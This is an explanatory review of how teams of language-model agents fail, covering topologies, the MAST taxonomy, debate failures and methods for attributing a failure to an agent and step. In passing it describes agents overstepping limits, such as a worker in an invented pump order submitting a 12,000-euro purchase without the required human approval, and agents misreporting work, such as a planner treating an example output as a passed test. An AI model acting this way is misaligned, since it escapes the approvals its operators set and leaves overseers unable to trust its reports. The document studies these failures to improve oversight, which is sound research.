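# Failure modes of interacting LLM agents in real deployments: opacity, inefficiency and drift

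## How teams of language-model agents coordinate

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that work on the same task and exchange messages or share a workspace. Since about 2023, developers have built such systems on large language models, so the agents coordinate by writing ordinary text to one another. These systems are typically used to do research across many web pages or to write and review software.

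A team of language-model agents can go wrong even when each agent does a reasonable job. The team is opaque when people cannot tell from the available record what its agents did or why, and inefficient when it uses more computation, time or money than the work needs, for instance because two agents run the same search. Semantic drift is a gradual change in what agents take a message, an instruction or a shared term to mean. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how small misinterpretations add up as each agent summarises or reframes what it received, until the last version no longer matches the first.

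### Agents, messages and context windows

A language model on its own produces one text in reply to another. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. In each round, the model reads its goal and what has happened so far, then writes a next step, such as a web search or a command. The software carries out that step and adds the result to what the model reads next. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* gives a common definition of agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop usually ends when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit that the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds. Many systems also pause at certain points so that a person can supply information or approval.

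In an invented example, a company hands the purchase of a batch of pumps to four agents. A lead agent divides the task among three workers and combines their results. The agents must find a supplier who can deliver by 1 March and ask a person before placing any order over 10,000 euros. The lead agent tells the first worker to list suppliers, the second to find out when each supplier could deliver, and the third to compare prices and prepare the order.

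When the first worker reports back, the lead agent receives only text. *GoAgent* (2026), a paper on generating team structures automatically, describes the usual mechanism. Each agent writes a response in natural language, and the software appends it to the prompt (the text a model reads before it writes) of every agent to which the team structure links the writer. Some systems use a more formal message format. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a set of rules for agents that run on different servers, a message has a role ("user" or "agent") and one or more parts, each holding text, a file or data. In agent teams, an experimental feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, every agent has a mailbox file, and the software tells the recipient that a message came from another agent and not from the user. In the pump order, that label matters if the third worker writes that the purchasing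 manager has agreed to 12,000 euros. The lead agent then has only a report of consent, because under Anthropic's rules one agent cannot give consent on a person's behalf.

A standard message format does not determine what the content means. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares messages between language models with those in older distributed software, where a program can reject a message whose date field holds no date. Messages between language models have roughly the expected form most of the time, and the receiving agent has to cope with the rest. The paper adds that a message in conventional software is either right or wrong, whereas the meaning of messages between language models can shift gradually over several exchanges with no obvious error in any of them.

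Each agent can also take into account only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers usually charge for. In Claude's research feature, described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the system cuts off the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory before it sends out any workers.

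Each agent has its own limited context window. One reason to use a team is that several agents can together read far more than one could, but information passes between them only if it is written down. A new member of a Claude Code team receives the general project files and the lead agent's written instruction, but none of the lead agent's conversation. In the pump example, the 10,000-euro rule reaches the third worker only if the lead agent includes it in the instruction. Passing a task, result or instruction from one agent to another is called a handoff. Short handoffs proved unreliable in the research system. When told to research "the semiconductor shortage", one worker looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every instruction needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources,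 and clear boundaries.

### Who may write to whom

A team's topology is the pattern of messages permitted among its agents. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of who communicates with whom, when, what and why, sorts the topologies of language-model teams into five classes. Two of them, a single coordinator and a hierarchy of coordinators, are closely related.

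In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the agent before it and writes only to the one after it. For the pump purchase, the first agent would list suppliers, the second would find delivery dates, and the third would prepare the order. A chain is easy to follow, and each agent has a narrow job. But the third agent sees only what the second passed on, and if the first missed a good supplier, no later agent can notice the omission.

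In a hub, workers report to a lead agent and do not write to each other. Larger teams stack several such layers into a hierarchy. The lead agent is the obvious place for people to look when supervising the team. However, the whole result depends on whether the lead agent reads the reports correctly, and it may have too many to read.

An open group lets any agent address any other. For example, a worker that learns a supplier closes for February could tell another directly. Many debate systems work this way, with agents criticising one another's answers. In experiments surveyed by Chen and colleagues, researchers have reported better reasoning from these systems than from a single agent. They have also reported repetitive discussion and conflicting accounts that no one reconciles. It is also hard to tell which exchange led to the improvement.

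In a shared workspace, agents post to a common store and read whatever seems relevant, rather than messaging each other directly. This lets agents join or leave without breaking a line of communication. However, each post has to make sense to readers its author did not have in mind, and readers have to find the posts that matter to them.

Working products mix these forms. A Claude Code team has a lead agent, direct messages between any two members and a shared list of tasks. According to *MESA* (2026), a paper on securing the channels between agents, a topology specifies which communications are possible, while the task and the routing during a run determine which messages feed into the final output. Even if all three workers can write to the lead agent, the order may depend on one sentence from one of them, which a diagram of the permitted links would not show an operator.

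### Who decides, who waits and how results combine

Two teams with the same links can behave differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore treat topology, the pattern of links, as one of seven choices that define how a team coordinates. The others are which agents take part and what inputs and outputs are expected of each, how authority is distributed, when agents act, how their results are combined, when the team stops, and how it responds to failures such as a missing reply. They note that developers often leave the response to failures implicit.

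Agent teams with the same communication links can differ in authority, with a lead agent deciding the answer in one and equals discussing it in another. They can also differ in timing, which determines who waits for whom. *COOP²* (2026), a study of cooperation in agent teams, describes a centralised arrangement in which the leader messages all followers and waits for their replies before planning. In its chain arrangement, the agents speak in turn, each waiting for the previous speaker. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent waits for a whole batch of workers to finish. This keeps coordination simple, but one slow search can hold up the whole system, and the lead agent cannot redirect a worker that is going in the wrong direction.

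Teams can combine their agents' results by taking a majority vote, trying to reach consensus, or having a judge agent make the final decision, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). If the answers are numbers, a team can average them. Averaging lets independent errors cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that all the agents share.

It is hard to measure how much such choices matter, because a more elaborate team often gets more tools or retrieved text as well, and either the coordination or the extra information could explain a difference in results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov varied only the coordination and kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools and the prompt template constant. Five teams estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All the questions had resolved after the model's training data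 ended, and web search was off.

The score was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. It breaks down as

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every team. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

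| Team | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three stages | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Independent agents, answers averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Lead agent with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 |

No team beat the market's own prices, which scored 0.152. The chain came closest, but it used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent agents. The two authors had recorded predictions for each design before the experiment, and the results matched only some of them. They expected a lead agent to improve calibration, but it did not. They also expected forced agreement to flatten differences of opinion and so reduce resolution, and that team had the lowest resolution of the five. They count this prediction as upheld, which is a little generous because they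 had also forecast a very low calibration error relative to the value the group converged on, and the team's error against real outcomes was the highest in the table.

None of the differences between teams was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.075). The paper estimates that about 500 questions would be enough to settle whether discussion until agreement is really worse, if the true gap is as large as the one observed. For now, the experiment suggests that how a team reaches its answer can matter even when the model is held fixed, though it tested only one model and one type of task.

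### Fixed workflows and flexible coordination

In everything described so far, a developer could have made the choices in advance. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow code paths set by a developer, and an agent if its models direct their own process. In flexible coordination, a team of agents directs its own process, deciding during the run who does what, whom to ask and when to stop.

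Suppose the second worker finds that no supplier on the list can deliver by 1 March. Unless the developer foresaw this case, a fixed workflow moves on to the price comparison with nothing to compare. A flexible team can send the first worker back to search abroad, or add a fourth worker to ask about partial deliveries.

Teams differ in how much of their coordination can change. A lead agent may choose the subtasks while the rest of the procedure stays fixed. In a Claude Code team, a member that finishes a task can pick up the next unassigned one that is ready to start. In the most flexible teams described in *A Technical Taxonomy*, roles, relationships and even the number of agents change over time. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) describes a shift in research from early systems with fixed roles, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, to methods that adapt the structure to the task. Its own method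 learns which agents should write to which in each round.

Flexibility lets a team take on work whose steps nobody can list beforehand. Research is the standard example, since each finding changes what to look for next. In an internal test with models from 2025, Anthropic found that a lead agent with workers outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the team divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it attributes the advantage of such teams mainly to their using enough tokens on the problem, so the figure does not isolate the value of flexibility.

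Flexible coordination makes agent teams less predictable. Two runs from the same starting point can take different and equally valid routes, and a small change to the lead agent can alter the workers' behaviour in ways its developers did not foresee. When agent teams are switched on in Claude Code, a team can form even if the user did not ask for one. People therefore cannot work out what happened in a given run from the design alone and need the trace, which is the full record of the run's messages, tool calls and results. Chen and colleagues find across the literature that flexible protocols recover better from errors but need more coordination. They recommend hybrids that adjust the structure to the phase of the task.

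### From numerical signals to ordinary language

Chen and colleagues describe three stages of research on how agents communicate. In the first, researchers trained agents together by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Systems such as CommNet (2016) let the agents share lists of numbers from inside their neural networks, and training shaped these signals to help with the task. The signals could work very well, but people could not interpret them, and agents from outside the original team could make little use of them.

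Researchers then restricted agents to a small set of discrete symbols and let them invent a language through repeated interaction, hoping it would have a structure that people could inspect. These languages were easier to inspect, but each population developed its own, and agents from separate training runs often could not understand each other. Each new language also had to be learned from scratch, which took considerable resources.

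Large language models seemed to solve both problems because they already share a language with people and other models. They can work with unfamiliar partners on unfamiliar tasks, and a supervisor can read their messages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), another survey, lists transparency and controllability among the reasons explicit messages remain the main form of communication in these teams, although some newer systems have gone back to exchanging internal numerical states.

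Chen and colleagues are more cautious about how much the readable text reveals. In their comparison of the approaches, they rate the interpretability of language-model communication as "high at surface level, uncertain at control level". Anyone can read a worker agent's message that a price is within the limit, but the text does not show whether that message led the lead agent to place the order. Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* cites an experiment in which language-model agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated rounds simply by observing one another's choices.

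## What recorded failures show about breakdowns between agents

Researchers have studied where agent teams break down by collecting traces of failed runs and labelling what went wrong in each. Two studies have done this on a large scale, one of teams that write software, solve mathematics problems or carry out everyday computer tasks, and the other of teams that debate the answer to a question.

### The MAST taxonomy

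Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by reading traces without a list of expected failures. Six experts went through 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five open-source frameworks for running agent teams. They noted every failure they saw and grouped similar ones until further reading turned up nothing new. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

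The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, too many to label by hand, so the researchers used a model judge (a language model that grades or labels the output of other models) to label most of them. The judge, OpenAI's o1, had an agreement score of 0.77 with the human experts. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

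The MAST taxonomy lists 14 failure modes in three groups. System design issues, such as unclear roles or stopping rules, account for 44.2% of the recorded failures. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, and missing or poor checking of results for 23.5%. These percentages are shares of all failures in the dataset, so a run with three failures counts three times.

MAST groups failure modes by where they come from. The last column of the table below, which is not part of MAST, sorts them by their main effect. A few modes could reasonably fit under a different effect.

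| Failure mode | MAST group | Share of failures | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | System design | 15.7% | Waste |
| Not recognising when to stop | System design | 12.4% | Waste |
| Restarting the conversation | Misalignment | 2.2% | Waste |
| Drifting from the task | Misalignment | 7.4% | Lost meaning |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% | Lost meaning |
| Losing conversation history | System design | 2.8% | Lost meaning |
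| Ignoring another agent's input | Misalignment | 1.9% | Lost meaning |
| Withholding information | Misalignment | 0.8% | Lost meaning |
| Acting against one's stated reasoning | Misalignment | 13.2% | Hidden error |
| Checking incorrectly | Verification | 9.1% | Hidden error |
| Checking partly or not at all | Verification | 8.2% | Hidden error |
| Disobeying the task specification | System design | 11.8% | None of the three |
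| Stopping too early | Verification | 6.2% | None of the three |
| Disobeying the role specification | System design | 1.5% | None of the three |

Sorted this way, about 30% of the failures are mainly waste, another 30% hide an error, and about 20% involve lost meaning. In the remaining 20%, a team ignores a requirement, stops early or lets an agent step outside its role.

The waste is sometimes obvious. In one trace, an assistant agent correctly replied that a problem about gift ribbon lacked the numbers needed to solve it, but its partner kept telling it to continue.

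When one agent misreads another's message, it can hide a problem from a supervisor. In a team of agents that fixes software bugs, the agent responsible for running tests wrote that its output was only an example, but the planning agent thanked it for running the test and took the test as passed. A supervisor who read only the planner's messages would also have believed that the test had passed.

In one case of lost meaning, an agent managing a music account asked its supervisor agent for an access token, a temporary code that lets software into an account. The supervisor looked up the password and used that as the token. Another team of agents was asked how much a man had spent at a market. It worked out that he had spent $4,500, but gave the $5,500 he had left as its answer. Both changes of meaning were sudden. The MAST mode closest to semantic drift is drifting from the task, but it covers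 any departure from the task, sudden or gradual.

A failure can be common without being harmful. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, agents repeated steps in 20% of both successful and failed runs. Not recognising when to stop appeared only in failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents running on newer models and also found that repetition did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 71% and 59%. How much incorrect checking matters seems to depend on the system. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, while in ChatDev the figures were 25% and 20%.

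Many of these failures also occur in single agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer, and most of the failure modes still applied in some form. Even withheld or ignored messages had a counterpart: an agent losing track of its own state from one step to the next. The MAST counts therefore show how teams fail, but not how often a single agent would have made the same mistakes.

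### How debates end in the wrong answer

Debates make the exchange between agents easier to examine, because each agent answers alone before it sees the others' answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with teams of three, five or seven agents. The tasks included medical, financial and ethical questions as well as programming. In the usual procedure, the agents saw one another's answers, reasoning and stated confidence after the first round, and could revise their own answers for up to four more rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator agent chose the answer.

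The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues studied the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round, and sorted the errors into six categories. One debate could have errors in several:

- failure to recover from an error or take up a correction (94.9% of failed debates)
- flawed agreement or decision-making (83.4%)
- poor coordination, including bad decisions by a moderator (53%)
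- misuse of tools or evidence (45%)
- faulty reasoning or misunderstanding of the task (43%)
- poor communication, such as agents failing to challenge a weak argument (14%)

Two specific errors each occurred in more than half of the failed debates. In premature consensus (59.6%), agents settle on an answer without independently checking it. In persistent wrong framing (62.1%), they keep using a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a correction or an alternative. The agents buying pumps would make the second error if they took "deliver by 1 March" to mean that the supplier must dispatch the pumps by then, and kept comparing dispatch dates after one agent pointed out that the pumps must arrive by that date.

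Pitre and colleagues then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. They excluded programming tasks, which left 2,277 failures, and weighted these to match the mix of questions among the successes. As a result, the rate of premature consensus is 71% in the comparison but 59.6% across all 3,211 failures.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
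| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Any flawed agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Successful debates contained an average of 2.4 errors, and 91.2% contained at least one. An error is therefore a poor predictor of failure. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful debates differ from failed ones in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

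That conclusion is plausible, but the table probably overstates the evidence for it. When a model labelled the debates, it had to explain what went wrong in the failures, whereas for the successes it was not told the outcome and was allowed to report no errors. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this difference and interpret only the large gaps. The definitions are also partly circular. A team that drops a wrong framing in time counts as having recovered, and often reaches the right answer as a result. The contrast between 8% and 60% therefore partly restates that some teams ended up right and others wrong.

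### Why the second round matters

More errors occurred in the second round than in any other. In the first round, agents could not influence each other, so they made individual mistakes, such as misreading the question. In the second, they saw each other's answers for the first time, and reasoning errors became less common but errors of agreement increased. Later rounds had fewer new errors, and more of those were failures to correct old ones.

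Early agreement also seems to make agents less responsive to evidence. Compared with agents at the same stage of other debates, agents that had reached a premature consensus were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. This is a correlation, and a hard question could cause both the early agreement and the later mistakes.

Debate mostly preserved the initial majority's answer. The final answer was right about 91% of the time when the initial majority was right, but only about a third of the time when the majority was wrong. Teams corrected a wrong majority much more often on medical questions (about 61%) than on ethical ones (about 11%), perhaps because agents discussing medicine had more evidence to appeal to.

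The agents' stated confidence was little help in telling wrong answers from right ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, it rose by an average of 10.5 points over debates that ended in a wrong answer and 5.5 points over those that ended in a right one. Agents finished at 89 when they were wrong and 93 when they were right. A lead agent would therefore gain little by trusting the most confident worker.

### Team size, hierarchy and access to evidence

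To see what a developer could change, Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions for both.

Letting agents retrieve relevant text made the largest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Premature consensus and wrong framing also became less common overall. Much of this gain may have little to do with communication, since agents without the relevant facts often cannot answer however well they work together.

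Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the larger teams were less likely to accept a correct minority's answer. Teams of seven overruled agents who were right at the start in 17.7% of all debates, compared with 11.4% for teams of three. Those agents persuaded a wrong majority in only 2.5% of all debates with seven agents, down from 7.9% with three.

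Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth between answers less, but did not reduce the number of failures. Giving agents explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect.

Cemri and colleagues had more success with changes to a team's structure. They tested ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, of which it originally solved 25%. Clarifying roles and letting only senior agents end a discussion raised this to 34.4%. A different change kept the work in a loop until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it had passed every review. With this change, ChatDev solved 40.6%. Because there were so few tasks, these gains amount to three and five extra programs.

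For a mathematics team using GPT-4, an improved prompt that asked for a check of the answer raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while splitting the work among three specialists made no significant difference. With GPT-4o, both changes helped. A new structure may help more when it adds a real check than when it only adds another agent's opinion. That would fit the weak effect of supervisors in the debates, but neither study tested this explanation directly.

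### How far the counts can be trusted

Labelling a failure involves judgement, even for people. In one MAST trace, a supervisor agent tried to use an email address to log in to a phone app. The phone agent had read that the username must be a phone number, but reported only that the login had failed. The failure is labelled in MAST as withholding information, but the supervisor also failed to ask why the login did not work. Similar symptoms can have different causes, and identifying which agent is responsible is a separate problem.

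Model judges add to the uncertainty. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, compared several model judges on the same failures and found that they could disagree about the detailed cause. Pitre and colleagues checked their labels on 200 debates and found that they matched human ones well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for specific errors on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. But when a model labelled 304 debates for premature consensus twice in another part of their work, using nearly identical definitions, the two sets of labels agreed on only 81% of the debates.

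The tasks are also narrower than real work. MAST mostly covers benchmark problems, including small programs such as chess and Sudoku. Cemri and colleagues tried to include Manus, a commercial agent, but could not get full traces of its runs. The debates leave out long projects in which agents work mainly through shared files or memory.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures in real software projects from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs, and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST. In a check of 50 individual cases, the figure was 78%. All 14 MAST modes had a counterpart in the newer taxonomy, and MAST made finer distinctions about coordination. MAST therefore seems to describe real failures between agents but miss much of what goes wrong in the software around them.

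### Whether better models will solve the problem

Most of the models in these studies are old or small. MAST relies mainly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and earlier or smaller models. The debates used open models with 3 billion to about 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the largest being GPT-OSS-120B.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. They point out that changing a team's design improved results with the same model. Design therefore matters, but a better model might also have fixed the same failures.

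Their comparison of two open models, with 100 ChatDev runs each, is more informative. Replacing CodeLlama 7B with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B cut the number of runs that lost conversation history from 46 to 1 and the number that drifted from the task from 76 to 9, but the number that repeated steps only fell from 97 to 96. When the same Qwen model ran in MetaGPT, which is organised more like an assembly line, only 35 runs repeated steps, and the number that failed to recognise when to stop fell from 94 in ChatDev to 3. In this comparison, the stronger model prevented most of the lost history and task drift, while repetition and failure to stop depended mostly on the framework.

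In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of capability across a wider range of models. They gave one copy of a model a complete puzzle, then split the same puzzle between two copies that had to exchange messages. The models could solve the puzzles alone, so a lower score for the pair mostly reflected trouble working together. Across 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the drop in success rate shrank steadily as capability rose. It was about half for the weakest models, and even the strongest did somewhat worse in pairs.

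Failed pairs often made up facts or did not ask each other for missing ones. Others never combined their information, or accepted an answer without reworking it. Adding one instruction for each of these four problems recovered about 38% of the loss. That is encouraging for such a simple fix, but the experiment covered only pairs of agents on artificial puzzles.

MAST failures also occurred in the forecasting experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found one case in which criticism from other agents overrode a correct minority view, and another in which the later stages of a chain stated a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. These individual cases do not show how common such failures are.

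*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test with recent models, covering more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private information and acted for a different person or organisation, sometimes with conflicting interests. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only when the system's rules forced them to.

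In one run, an agent preparing a legal document listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it. The first agent had never contacted the second. Lead agents also regularly submitted their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

Missing checks thus remain a problem with much stronger models than those in MAST. But the setting is harder than ordinary teamwork toward a shared goal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues describe which failures occur without estimating how often. Rerunning the seven MAST frameworks with 2026 models would be the most direct way to find out which of the original failures have become rarer, but none of these studies did so.

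## Why a complete log can leave a failure unexplained

Taxonomies such as MAST sort failures by kind. To fix a team of agents, a developer also has to identify which agent caused a particular failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution, and people can fail at it even when every message is in plain English and the trace has no gaps.

### Three steps to blame for one order

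Suppose the team buying pumps places an order for 12,000 euros without asking anyone. The trace has twelve steps, and three of them look like mistakes:

- At step 2, the lead agent writes the third worker's instruction and leaves out the rule that a person must approve any order over 10,000 euros.
- At step 7, the third worker reports a price of 9,600 euros, forgetting delivery and tax. The lead agent sees a figure under the limit and tells it to go ahead.
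- At step 11, the third worker sees a total of 12,000 euros at the checkout and submits the order.

The third worker had not been given the rule it broke. The lead agent eventually applied the rule, but to a figure that was too low.

Researchers usually settle such cases by looking for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a minimum:

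decisive step = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }

Under this definition, the decisive error in the pump order could be step 2 or step 7. If the third worker had received the rule, it might have stopped at the checkout and asked a person, which would make step 2 decisive. But it might also have treated the lead agent's go-ahead as the approval it needed. The order would then still have gone out, and step 7 would be decisive.

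The answer depends on what the worker would have done with an instruction it never received, and the trace records only what did happen. To find out, someone has to restore the team to its state just before step 2, correct the instruction and let the agents carry on. One rerun may not be enough, because agents do not always behave the same way twice. If the order waited for approval in 11 of 20 reruns, correcting step 2 would have prevented the failure only about half the time, and it would be unclear whether step 2 meets the definition.

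Choosing the earliest such step is also a convention. Correcting step 11 would have stopped the order too, and a developer might find that step easier to fix.

### What makes readable traces hard to explain

Many traces are too long for a model to read at once. *SAFARI*, a system for diagnosing failed agents, was built for traces that no longer fit in even the largest context windows. It gives a model tools to search a trace and read parts of it.

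Runs with identical starting points can also differ. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. The agent succeeded every time on 77 tasks, failed every time on 28, and had mixed results on the other 45. An odd-looking step in a failed trace may therefore also occur in successful runs, where it does no harm.

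To locate the damage, Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from many points in each failed run and counted how often it went on to succeed. This gives V(t), the probability of success after step t. The loss at a step is

loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Over a whole failed run, these losses add up to the agent's original chance of success. In 17 of the 47 measured failures, a single step accounted for at least half of the decline. In the other 30, the agent's chances declined over several steps, so naming one decisive step would misrepresent a gradual process.

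Those runs had only one agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied how responsibility divides among many agents in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. They reran each simulation, keeping some of the agents' actions and replacing others with safe actions chosen by experts. An action's share of the blame is its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of the average risk it adds across these combinations. A small group of agents usually drove the extreme event, such as a market crash, but finding that group took about a thousand sampled combinations.

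Errors often surface long after they occur. In the simulated economies, most of the risk had built up early, with 46% to 79% of the time before the event still remaining, depending on the model. In the markets and social networks, it mostly built up just before the event. The largest drop in the coding agent's chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run, often before the agent had edited any code. In one case, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a program, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Someone reading the log would be unlikely to stop at a file search.

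*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with conventional software, where a program raises an error at the point of failure. An agent may raise no error and deliver a fluent, finished-looking result that is wrong. Developers call this a silent failure, and it means people may not even know which traces to examine.

### How well models find the decisive step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark as a standard test of failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs by agent teams, in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The 126 short runs average about 9 steps, and the 58 long runs average about 52.

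The benchmark's reported accuracy for naming the step was 25.5% on short traces and 8.8% on long ones. Naming the agent is easier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading each long trace all at once, named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9%. Such a judge might correctly blame the third worker for the pump order but name the checkout as the decisive error when it was the incomplete price.

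Specialised methods have since improved on these results. One of the best documented is in *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A model first lists every small deviation in the trace. It then draws a graph of dependencies between steps, linking an earlier step to a later one only if it classifies the earlier step as both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

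A second model then checks the neighbouring steps. It writes a corrected version of the trace up to each step, predicts how the run would have ended, and scores how close that ending is to the right answer. The method follows the graph forwards and backwards for as long as the score improves, then chooses among the few steps collected.

In one trace, a team of agents had to find a character missing from a short computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the lead agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 on the grounds that better definitions alone would not have fixed the result, but nobody reran the team to check. The method also requires the correct answer, which operators of real systems often do not have.

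Across six models, DCFA averaged 44.8% on short traces and 20.7% on long ones, beating the best earlier method in the comparison by about 12.5 and 4 points respectively. It took about 300 seconds per trace, compared with 15 seconds for a single reading.

Newer models have closed much of this gap without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models Who&When traces and simply asked them to find the decisive step.

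| Method and model | Step accuracy, short traces | Step accuracy, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When as published in 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Plain instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Plain instruction, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

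The comparison is rough because the test behind the last three rows appears to be small. The percentages are consistent with only 63 short and 28 long traces, so a single long trace would shift a long-trace score by more than three points. The long traces averaged 29 steps.

Other methods from 2026 bring small improvements. Liao and colleagues trace the final error backwards through the messages that led to it, marking where a mistake entered, where an agent passed it on and where someone corrected it. They also check separately for loops in which agents make no progress. Their method beat the previous best step results on Who&When by 4.4 points on short traces and 3.45 on long ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant detail before a model reads the trace, and finds the right step 50.0% of the time and the right agent 72.3%. *BLADE* (2026) averages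 57.6% for the step and 66.8% for the agent over five sets of traces. In the same comparison, simply reading the whole trace found the right step 52.0% of the time, more than any of the other six methods compared with *BLADE*.

### Can a capable model read the log for us?

These results give some support to the idea that capable models will solve the problem by reading whatever people cannot. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long traces that Zheng and colleagues used, which could save a developer hours of searching.

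Smaller models may hold more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states, to identify the decisive step. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe found the step in 47.6% of short traces, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that locate the step and those that write the answer raised the accuracy of the model's answers to 30.2%.

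However, all these scores measure agreement with a person who also read only the trace. Shen and colleagues had an independent standard because they used restarts to measure where the coding agent's chances of success fell. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. Of the 95 distinct steps that the models marked and the researchers tested, 64 showed no drop. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

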